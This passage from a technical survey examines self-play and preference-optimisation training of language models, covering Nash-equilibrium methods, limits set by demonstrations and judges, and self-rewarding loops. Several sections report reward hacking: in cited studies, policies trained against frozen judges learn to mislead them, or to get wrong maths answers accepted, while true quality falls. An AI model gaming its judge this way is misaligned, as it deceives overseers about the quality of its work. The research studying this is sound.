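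GPT-4o provided the gold responses and training scores and was also the opponent and judge in these tests, so some of the gain may come from imitating its style. When larger models from the students' own families provided the training scores instead, Llama kept 62% of its gain against GPT-4o and Mistral kept 82%. This is only a partial check, because GPT-4o still judged the evaluation. Answers also became longer, from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral.

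Tsai and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure in a separate series of Llama runs. The table gives win rates against GPT-4o in per cent.

| Version | Length-controlled | Raw | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.90 | 41.77 | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 36.97 | 40.91 | 2,648 |
| Gold response always wins | 35.17 | 41.99 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the gold response wins | 37.98 | 38.62 | 4,802 |
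| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.00 | 41.61 | 2,489 |

Each part seems to add 6 to 9 points to the length-adjusted win rate, but most of the raw win rates are within a point of one another. The full procedure also produced the longest answers, and nobody has checked the adjustment for answers this long. The last version started from a different checkpoint. Compared with a run from the same checkpoint, dropping the earlier pairs lowered the win rate by 9.9 points with the adjustment and 3.5 without it.

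The number of responses per prompt made little difference, with the length-controlled score staying between 43.9% and 46.0% for one, three, five or seven responses. With one response, the model's output is compared only with GPT-4o's and never with another of its own, so there is no self-play. That version scored 44.9%, about the same as the version with five responses, so self-play brought no measurable benefit in this setup.

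Varying the required margin from one to five points changed the score by at most 2.4 points, even though the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. These runs used different training scripts, and with the standard margin of two they scored 37.7% instead of 43.9%. Changing the implementation therefore moved the score about as much as removing a component did. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in the table comes from the component.

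### INPO, magnetic preference optimization, EGPO and Nash Prox

Methods with last-iterate guarantees have a stronger claim to approaching an equilibrium, but the evidence from language models again consists of win rates. Tsai and colleagues cite a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 42.6% for INPO, from a run that started with a supervised Llama-3-8B model and used an open-weight model to compare pairs of responses. The score is a win rate against one fixed opponent, and an equilibrium policy need not maximise it.

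Zhou and colleagues compared several methods under one preference model, a version of Gemma-2-2B that they trained to choose between two responses. They started each policy from another copy of Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on demonstrations, and trained it for ten epochs on prompts about safety. They used the same preference model to judge the results. For each method, they chose the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference policy. The table shows the higher of these two win rates and the range of results against EGPO's two checkpoints.

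| Method | Against the reference, % | Against EGPO, % |
|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | 72.8 | 42.1–43.6 |
| Nash-MD | 72.9 | 44.0–46.7 |
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2 | 25.8–26.4 |
| Magnetic preference optimization | 71.9 | 46.9–49.4 |
| EGPO | 77.4 | not applicable |

Zhou and colleagues do not give INPO its own row because they consider it a minor modification of online mirror descent. They did not test iterative DPO, so their comparison does not show what EGPO gains over iterative DPO.

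Using the same judge for training and testing is appropriate for measuring distance from equilibrium, but these figures leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference. All the methods in the table are meant to reach a regularised equilibrium, which can lose to a policy further from the reference, as in the previous section's two-response example. EGPO's lead could therefore mean that it got closer to that equilibrium or that it moved further from the reference.

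Magnetic preference optimization beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons, with win rates of 51% to 54%, although Nash-MD did slightly better against the reference. Zhou and colleagues call this non-transitive behaviour. But both methods beat the reference, and every result in their comparison fits a single order with EGPO at the top, so there is no cycle. Munos and colleagues' 14 models also produced no cycle larger than the sampling error. There could still be cycles among individual responses, but neither experiment shows the equilibrium solving a problem that a reward could not.

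The Nash Prox experiment is the only one of these to include DPO in an online form, where the model generates new responses as it trains. Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on demonstrations to get the starting model, then used a Gemma-2-2B model as the judge during training and Gemma-3-27B as the judge for evaluation. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against its starting model, 53.4% against online DPO and 56.3% against online IPO, with a margin of error of 1.7 points for the last two. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours with the available code.

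### Approaching the equilibrium without training

Best-of-Nash (*Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, 2026) avoids most of these difficulties. It exactly solves the game among N sampled responses. The paper also proposes a faster alternative, Nash Mirror Descent, which starts with equal probabilities for the N responses, repeatedly raises the probabilities of those with high win rates, and returns the average of all its policies. Averaging is practical here because each policy is only a list of N numbers.

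The equilibrium among the samples may still be far from the one among all possible responses. Two quantities determine the guarantee. The first, ε, is the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs of responses from the base policy. The second, C, is the largest value of E_{y∼π}[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over all policies π, where π_ref is the base policy. Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3εC under the true preferences, provided that

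N ≥ 4C log(2/ε)

The bound for Nash Mirror Descent is 5εC. The paper also constructs games in which no method can do better than a constant times εC.

C equals one divided by the probability of the least likely response (own calculation). With 100 equally likely responses, C is 100. An error of 0.001 then guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.3, and the theorem requires about 3,000 samples. For whole responses from a language model, C is far larger, and the 300-token response discussed earlier would alone put it above 10^66. Since a duality gap can never exceed one, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the full game.

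In experiments on three preference datasets, both methods did substantially better than the base policy, and on the summarisation dataset they matched the win rate of fine-tuned models. This comparison is a useful baseline for training methods because it shows how much can be gained by using the preference model to choose among the base policy's own responses. A similar win rate does not mean that either policy is close to the equilibrium of the full game.

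### Closer to equilibrium or better tuned?

The results of Tiapkin and colleagues suggest that distance from the equilibrium does not explain the differences between language models, because the ranking of methods in their artificial game did not carry over well. Online DPO, which does not aim for the equilibrium, diverged in the game. On the language model, it came second and beat online IPO, which targets the regularised equilibrium, 52.8% of the time.

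Implementation details had large effects. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD beat Nash-MD-PG about 70% of the time, although the two implement nearly the same idea. That gap is larger than the one between Nash-MD and EGPO. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates, and the choice changed win rates by 5 to 10 points. Their version of SPPO performed slightly worse than its starting model, but they draw no conclusion about SPPO because they had tuned little besides the learning rate. By comparison, Nash Prox's advantage over online DPO is small, with a win rate only 3.4 points above 50%.

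The existing experiments therefore give good reason to think that some of these methods train better models than their baselines, but little reason to attribute the improvement to the equilibrium. A better test would give every method the same preference model and tuning effort, and would separate prompts whose responses form a preference cycle from prompts where one response beats all others. On the second kind, the unpenalised Nash target is the same as the target of an accurate reward, so any advantage would have to come from the training procedure. An advantage mainly on the cyclic prompts, together with a smaller gap against reranked or specially trained opponents, would be evidence that aiming for the equilibrium helps.

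## Why does a fixed source of data or preferences limit the gains?

Repeating self-play can bring a model closer to its target, but the target depends on fixed data or preferences. A model that matches its demonstrations has their average quality, and a model at the equilibrium of a preference model inherits the preference model's mistakes. A penalty for moving away from a frozen reference policy also limits how much more likely any response can become. The final model can still be much better than the starting one, especially when training uses preferences, because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one.

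### Matching the demonstrations

Let q(x,y) be any measure of a response's quality, for example one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. A policy's average quality depends only on the probabilities it gives to responses, so when π equals p_data,

E_{y∼π}[ q(x,y) ] = E_{y∼p_data}[ q(x,y) ]

This holds for every quality measure and any number of rounds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model. The demonstrations in their experiment came from an OpenAI model, so the ceiling was probably well above the 7B model's initial performance.

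A model close to p_data cannot do much better than the demonstrations either. If quality is scored from zero to one, the average quality of the model's responses differs from that of the demonstrations by at most the total variation distance between π and p_data, which is at most √(KL(p_data‖π)/2) by Pinsker's inequality. In the earlier example, p_data gives the two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model starts at 0.5 each. The divergence is then 0.193, so the averages can differ by at most 0.31. If the first response is correct and the second is wrong, they differ by 0.30 (own calculation). So a SPIN model that scores far above its demonstrations is not close to p_data.

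The ceiling applies to the fixed point, but a run can exceed it before converging. In this example, with λ = 0.5, the first exact SPIN round overshoots to 94% accuracy, although only 80% of the demonstrations are correct.

When several people write the demonstrations, p_data is a mixture of their distributions. If each person is equally likely to answer each prompt, the mixture's average quality is the mean of the contributors' averages, so it cannot exceed the best contributor's. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this as its first proposition and then shows how a model can still outperform the best contributor.

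### Beating the demonstrators at low temperature

The ceiling applies when the model samples from its distribution as it is. People often sample at a low temperature, which makes likely outputs even more likely. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations for a question are correct and the errors are spread evenly over 40 different wrong answers. A model that matches the demonstrations is right 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, it is right 98.9% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, its accuracy approaches 100% (own calculation). Language models apply temperature to each token rather than to the whole answer, so the effect on them is only roughly the same.

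Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data. They prove that sampling at low temperature acts like a majority vote among the experts. The vote beats the best expert when a single expert sometimes answers at random, or when each expert is reliable in one field and guesses in the others.

For example, suppose ten experts each know the answers to a different tenth of a multiple-choice test with four options, and guess the rest. Each expert scores 32.5% on average. A model that imitates all ten also scores 32.5% on average when it samples at temperature 1. But on every question the model gives the right answer a probability of 32.5% and each wrong answer 22.5%, so its most likely answer is always right (own calculation).

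To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on records of online chess games, with a different limit on the players' ratings for each model. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. A chess engine estimated that lowering the first model's temperature raised its chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training games were less diverse. Moves in common positions did vary less in that dataset, but a comparison of three datasets cannot establish the cause.

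Voting only helps if the errors are scattered. If 40% of the demonstrations for a question are right and 45% contain the same mistake, low-temperature sampling makes that mistake more frequent and reduces accuracy on the question from 40% to zero. On a test split evenly between such questions and the 60% questions above, accuracy would be 50% with either normal or zero-temperature sampling (own calculation).

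*Transcendence* deals with this kind of denoising, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other routes. The first is skill selection, in which experts mostly write about what they know. If the relevant expert in the ten-person example wrote 80% of the demonstrations for each question, 85% of the answers would be right, although no expert could score more than 32.5% on the whole test (own calculation). The model could then beat every expert by imitation alone, but it wouldn't exceed the ceiling, because p_data itself is 85% right. The second is skill generalisation, in which the model learns to combine knowledge from different experts. The taxonomy leaves out the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues stress that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

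These gains do not require self-play, since a supervised model with the same target would have them too. SPIN can have a related effect, however. If the starting policy gave all responses equal probability, one exact round with regularisation strength λ would produce a policy proportional to p_data^(1/λ), which is p_data sampled at temperature λ (own calculation). Real runs start from a fine-tuned model, so the update exaggerates whatever distinguishes the demonstrations from that model's answers. If the demonstrations are right more often than those answers, a run that overshoots p_data may train the model to have some of the benefit of low-temperature sampling.

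### What a preference model determines

The average quality of demonstrations does not limit SPPO or the Nash methods, because their labels come from a preference model. But that model determines the equilibrium. Each new round collects the model's judgements of new responses, which reveal more about the model but nothing more about people. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on the model's outputs can contain more information about people's preferences than the model itself does, so more rounds can only make better use of the information already there.

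How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Let P be people's true preferences and P̂ the preference model, and suppose the two differ by at most ε on every pair of responses. If π̂ is an equilibrium of P̂, then for any opponent π'

P(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ π') − ε ≥ 1/2 − ε

The first step holds because a win rate is an average over pairs, and each pair is off by at most ε. The second follows from the definition of an equilibrium. With ε = 0.05, the policy wins at least 45% of the time against every opponent under the true preferences, so its true duality gap is at most 0.1.

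A small error in the preference model can still change the policy completely, because with two responses the equilibrium policy always gives the one the majority prefers. If response A is preferred to B 51% of the time but the preference model estimates 49%, the policy will always give B instead of A. Its win rate against A is then 49%, only one percentage point below the 50% it would get by giving A.

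The guarantee fails if the error is large on even a few pairs. Suppose P̂ is perfect except for one odd response z. People would reject z every time, but P̂ gives it a 51% chance of beating any other response. Then z is a Condorcet winner under P̂, so the equilibrium policy always gives z, even though z's true win rate against any other response is zero. An ordinary accuracy test would almost certainly miss the problem. If the starting policy writes z once in a billion responses, the average error over pairs of that policy's responses is about 10^(−9) (own calculation). The Best-of-Nash guarantee in the previous section contains the factor C because a policy can concentrate, as here, on responses that were rare when the preference model's error was measured.

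### What happens to policies trained against a frozen judge

Human labels are too expensive for measuring this effect over a whole training run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used its labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖μ), these formulas fitted the gold score:

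choosing the best of n samples: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is four times its value at the gold score's peak. With reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4 (own calculation). A KL penalty acted like early stopping: it kept the policy from moving as far but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

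Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates replace the gold score.

The pattern persists with recent models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its labels. Most policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning first eventually received the highest possible score from their training judge, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

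One experiment by Liu and colleagues is similar to SPPO. A judge compared pairs of responses, and each response's reward was its average win rate against other responses from the same policy. The judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge on 90% of test pairs, but training a policy with it still led to what they call severe reward hacking.

Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict which judges policies would learn to exploit. A 14B judge without reasoning scored 0.88 for agreement with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect, and policies learned to exploit it. A 4B judge that reasoned first scored only 0.86, but the policies trained on it received high gold scores. One of these policies had learned to write text that misled the gold judge instead of doing the task. It also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time on a public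 benchmark. A high win rate under an independent judge may therefore reflect a weakness that judge shares with the gold judge, which is a further reason for caution about the AlpacaEval scores in earlier sections.

Researchers can check answers to maths problems directly. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, without a KL penalty, against frozen judges that were given the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. With a 3B judge, the share of the smaller policy's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four points. Training on true labels raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were what limited its gains. The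 smaller policy showed no clear gain from true labels either, so its lack of progress may have had another cause. Better judges did less damage, and with a 7B judge both policies ended at about the accuracy they started with.

The accuracies above are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points with random sampling but by only 3.5 points with greedy decoding, a gain within the margin of error. Training mostly shifted probability onto answers the model would already have given at low temperature. Self-play gains measured with random sampling may include the same effect.

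Using several judges helps only partly. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it. Wrong answers that convince one judge can also convince judges from other model families.

### How far a fixed set of comparisons can go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement M comparisons can support at all. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt. If the policy's KL divergence from the base policy is at most K, its average gain in quality is at most

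σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The second term in the minimum comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. The first term arises because a policy must move away from the base policy to be selective.

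In self-play with a moving reference, K can grow with each round while M stays the same. With 60,000 comparisons and p = 1, the bound stops rising when K reaches 11.7, at a gain of 4.8 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this limit only to 5.3 (own calculation). The actual gain may peak earlier and then decline, as Gao and colleagues found.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70B gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M). A curve in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in all settings. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The bound also depends on the assumption that judging one response gives no information about similar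 ones. A real preference model does generalise between similar responses, so the formula does not strictly limit what it can achieve.

### What the reference policy rules out

A penalty towards a frozen reference adds a limit that would remain even with perfect preferences. With its normalising constant, the regularised equilibrium from an earlier section is

π*(y) = μ(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*)/τ ) / Z

A win rate lies between zero and one, so the exponential lies between 1 and e^(1/τ). Z is the average of the exponential over responses from μ, so it is at least one. Therefore

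π*(y) ≤ e^(1/τ) μ(y)

No response can become more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference. At τ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

Summing the inequality over responses shows that it also holds for any set of them, such as all correct solutions to a problem. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 solves it at most 2.2% of the time, however strongly people prefer correct solutions. The actual rate can be much lower. If correct solutions always beat wrong ones and all other comparisons are ties, the odds of a correct solution grow by a factor of only e^(1/(2τ)), or 148, so the equilibrium solves the problem about 0.015% of the time (own calculation).

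A smaller τ removes this limit in practice. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their experiments, which makes the factor about 10^54. SPPO has no frozen reference, so each exact update can multiply a response's probability by up to e^(η/2), and these factors compound across rounds (own calculation).

In both cases, preference-based self-play is also limited because it directly reinforces only the responses it samples. SPPO sampled five responses per prompt, so a response with a probability of 1% had about a 5% chance of appearing. But a trait found in 1% of responses to all prompts would appear about 3,000 times among the 300,000 responses of the original run (own calculation). Self-play can therefore reinforce a general style much more easily than a rare solution to one problem.

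The same obstacle offers some protection against a faulty judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied the rate at which a policy produced each kind of faulty response by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In the 12 main runs where a policy learned to exploit its judge, it always exploited the kind with the highest product first. They had made these kinds of responses artificially common before training. In a control run without this step, only 5 of 76,800 samples contained them, and the policy did not exploit the judge. The odd response z from the earlier example would be the equilibrium in theory, but its probability is one in a billion, so a run of ordinary length would probably never find it.

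### When judging is easier than writing

A preference target can nevertheless be far better than both the demonstrations and the current model. Suppose a model writes a good answer 10% of the time, and a judge prefers a good answer to a bad one in 80% of comparisons and has no preference between answers of equal quality. At the unpenalised equilibrium, the model gives only good answers, and with a penalty of τ = 0.1, it gives good answers 69% of the time (own calculation). If 10% of the demonstrations were good, a model that matched them would stay at 10%.

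This judge is wrong in one comparison out of five, but the equilibrium still contains only good answers, because each good answer beats each bad one more often than not. A different judge could have the same accuracy by always ranking good answers above four fifths of the bad ones and below the remaining fifth. Its equilibrium would contain only bad answers. The equilibrium therefore depends on whether a judge's errors are random or consistent, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

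The idea that models verify answers better than they generate them is called the generation–verification gap. In Wang's experiments, before training, the 7B judge scored a random correct answer from the 1.5B policy above a random wrong one 87% of the time, while the policy itself solved 61% of the test problems. Training against this judge did not raise the policy's final accuracy, although these figures seemed to leave ample room for improvement. The policy could increase its reward by writing more of the wrong answers that the judge accepted, including one in which every step was correct except the last addition.

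The gap is less obvious for a smaller judge. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 60.5% of the problems but had only a 68% to 74% chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one, depending on the policy. Guessing would rank the answers correctly 50% of the time but solve almost none of the problems, so these figures do not suggest that the model found checking easier than solving.

The gap also varies with difficulty when a model checks its own work. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters improved at logic puzzles with two or three characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. Without the correct answers, it could not generate a training signal good enough to reach puzzles with six to eight characters. A model with 1 billion parameters often turned correct solutions into wrong ones while revising them,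 whereas models with 12 billion or more came closer to the results of training on correct answers.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes self-improvement as driven by the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions. As the gap shrinks, both abilities improve more slowly, and improvement may stop before the gap has closed. The gap was generally present in the paper's experiments with small Phi and Llama models. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against assuming that it always is, because the benefit of verification depends on the problem, the generator and the verifier. The survey also notes that models can correct an error in a user's message but fail to correct the same error in their own earlier output, which would make them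 weaker judges of their own answers.

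## What happens when the target changes during training?

Changing the target during training can improve a model beyond what a fixed target allows, but only if the changes bring in better judgement. If a preference model changes and then settles, self-play moves toward the equilibrium of the final preference model. If the language model judges itself, many endpoints are possible, and which one it reaches depends largely on the starting model. Proof checkers and people can supply judgements that the model could not have made itself.

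Chen and colleagues end the SPIN paper by suggesting that a changing target distribution could lift the ceiling set by human demonstrations. Suppose someone replaces the demonstrations with better ones after every round, so that the log-odds of a good answer under p_data rise by v each time. With exact SPIN updates and λ above 1/2, the model's log-odds eventually trail the target's by a constant λv (own calculation), so the model improves as fast as the demonstrations do. This leaves open where the better demonstrations would come from.

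### A preference model that changes and settles

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), which keeps SPPO's update but uses a different preference model P_t in each round. Let ε_t be the largest difference, over all pairs of responses, between the log-odds under P_t and those under the final preference model. The theorem adds two conditions to those of SPPO's theorem: the log-odds are bounded, and the average of ε_1 to ε_T falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The average policy then has a duality gap of order 1/√T in the final game.

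The short proof for SPPO in an earlier section shows where this condition comes from (own calculation). A difference of ε in log-odds changes a win probability by at most ε/4, so the bound gains one term:

P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + log(1/π_1(y)) / (ηT) + η/8 + ε̄/4

Here P is the final preference model and ε̄ is the average of the ε_t. If ε̄ vanishes more slowly than 1/√T, the average policy still converges, but more slowly. If ε̄ does not vanish, a permanent error can remain. The limit is therefore the equilibrium of the last preference model rather than the first, and it reflects the last model's mistakes. As with SPPO, the theorem does not cover the final policy.

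Huang and colleagues change the preference model according to a preset schedule. Their model computes the log-odds that y beats y' as the sum of two parts:

s(y, y') = [ r(y) − r(y') ] + v(y)ᵀ W v(y')

DSPPO changes the weights on two terms during training. The first is a Bradley–Terry difference in reward. The second uses a vector v for each response and a matrix W that flips the term's sign when the responses are swapped, so it can represent cycles. In round t, DSPPO multiplies the first term by 1 + a/√t and the second by 1 − a/√t. With a = 1, the main setting, the first round doubles the reward term and ignores the cyclic term. By the third round, the weights are 1.58 and 0.42. This schedule is meant to teach the model general differences in quality before the finer cyclic ones.

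The cyclic part may take effect too late to matter in a short run. In the A-B-C example, the split gives A, B and C rewards of 0.45, −0.27 and −0.18, plus a cyclic term of 1.48 that favours A over B, B over C and C over A. Under the schedule, A beats B and C in each of the first six rounds, and C first beats A in the seventh (own calculation). Huang and colleagues report results for three rounds.

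With a preference model built on Gemma-2B-it, DSPPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 44.75%, 1.75 points above SPPO with the same preference model. That gain is about the size of the standard error of one such score (own calculation). On Arena-Hard, DSPPO scored 46.8%, 3.2 points above the best baseline. With a preference model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SPPO scored higher than DSPPO on MT-Bench in the second round, 8.42 against 8.14.

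These runs use no new labels, because the schedule only reweights two parts of one trained model. Training aims for the same equilibrium that SPPO would with that model, so any benefit comes from how training approaches it.

### A model as its own judge

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and judge so that the judge would improve along with the policy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They kept a grading example only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had. They call the resulting model iteration 1.

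In the second and third of the three reported iterations, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. It then trained with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, using 3,964 pairs in the second iteration and 6,942 in the third.

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, % | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
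| Mean answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings, % of pairs | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K, % | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |

The win rates are not adjusted for length, and the answers more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and preferred later iterations to the supervised baseline by growing margins. On AlpacaEval, maths and logical reasoning improved little, and they conclude that the method mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

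The judge also improved, but mostly before the self-judging began. A model fine-tuned without the grading examples agreed with the human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the grading examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and the two self-judged rounds together raised it by another 3.0. With 541 evaluation examples, part of that last gain may be chance. Training also relied on two outside models. A fixed Llama 2 chat model wrote the new prompts, and the researchers used comparisons by Anthropic's Claude 2 to help decide when to stop each round.

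A fixed point of such a loop is a policy that its own judge cannot improve. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a prompt. Apart from grading noise, all four samples get the same score. Yuan and colleagues discard ties, so the prompt produces no training pair and the model stays the same, whether the answer is right or wrong. Each answer the model could settle on therefore has at least one fixed point, and the training rule favours the correct answer only if the judge scores it higher.

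### When confidence is the reward

The role of the starting model is clearest in a simplified version of the loop. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, replace the written grade with log π_t(y|x), so that the model rewards answers it already finds likely. With a penalty of weight β for leaving the previous policy, the exact update is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

which is the same as sampling at a lower temperature (own calculation). With two answers and β = 1, a starting probability of 0.6 rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds. A starting probability of 0.4 falls to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04. The answer that starts on top stays on top, even if it is wrong.

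Fu and colleagues prove a bound on how often the final model remains unsure, meaning that it gives its own most likely answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. After T rounds with n samples each, the share of such prompts is at most of order

(1/(γδ√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The quantity κ₀ is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability that the starting model gives its top answer. The constant c is the smallest probability that any model in the run gives its top answer on any prompt.

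Because the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially, Fu and colleagues conclude that more rounds overcome a poor starting model. "Poor" here means the model spreads its probability over many answers, not that its favourite is wrong. Even in that sense, the conclusion is too strong. The minimum in c includes the starting model, so κ₀ is at most 1/c and the second term in the brackets never exceeds the first. More rounds can therefore reduce the bound by at most half (own calculation).

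Another common reward is agreement among the model's own samples. In test-time reinforcement learning, a maths solution earns a reward if its final answer matches the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that each exact update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), and they prove that the policy converges to the starting policy restricted to responses that end in the initial majority answer. Their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises in every round. The second assumption is slightly too weak, since a probability can keep rising and still level off below one. The theorem does not apply to graders like that of Yuan and colleagues, which could in principle score a less common answer higher.

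### Improvement followed by collapse

Training with such rewards often works at first. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with the majority reward, accuracy on competition problems initially kept pace with training on the correct answers, but later fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly all the settings they tried eventually led to a decline, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

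Other confidence rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole response led to very short responses, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition.

To see whether training corrected errors, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding high-probability responses. Only three of the model's greedy answers changed between right and wrong. On the other 22 problems, training made the model more confident in its initial answer.

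The number of training problems also mattered. The majority reward led to collapse within 600 steps with 512 or more problems, but not with 32 or 128. Training on 32 problems improved accuracy on two competition benchmarks even when almost every initial majority answer was wrong. He and colleagues explain this by a general increase in confidence, which helps on other problems where the model's preferred answer is right. According to a later analysis, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), this spread of confidence between problems can protect against collapse. The paper attributes collapse to a different influence between problems, a direction of change that they share. In training without correct answers, removing that direction prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse. Collapse also grew with training set size and with the base model's entropy, a measure of how widely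 it spreads its probability.

A written judgement can also be wrong when the judge has no reference answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that self-play against such judges made answers more convincing but not more correct, and attributes this to the judges' preference for plausible answers.

Repeated training does not always cause drift. If a model trains by ordinary supervised learning on unfiltered samples of its own output, the expected loss is lowest when the model stays unchanged, so every policy is a fixed point (own calculation). *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated fine-tuning usually left a model's behavioural traits unchanged or weakened them. When supervised training did amplify a trait, the effect generally disappeared with a different random seed. DPO could amplify traits when each cycle continued from the latest model,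 and the text stayed fairly coherent, although sentences became shorter. This amplification disappeared when each cycle restarted from the initial model.

Self-judging works better when checking is much easier than solving. In the number puzzle Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can check a proposal by doing the arithmetic. When He et al. had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own proposals, its accuracy rose from just above 60% to more than 80%. With the base version, success depended on the wording of the grading prompt. The base models also began to exploit their own grading after about 200 steps, but the accuracy of the reward later recovered.

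### Answers that a program can check

In some areas of mathematics and coding, a program can check the model's answers. For example, the compiler for the programming language Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. The standard for a correct answer is fixed, as in chess, but the problems can change with the model's ability.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) on 3,323 Lean problems. SGS uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. In each round, one copy, the solver, makes eight attempts at every problem. For each unsolved problem, another copy, the conjecturer, writes an easier related one, which the solver also attempts. Lean checks all the proofs, and the solver learns from the correct proofs of problems it solves at most half the time.

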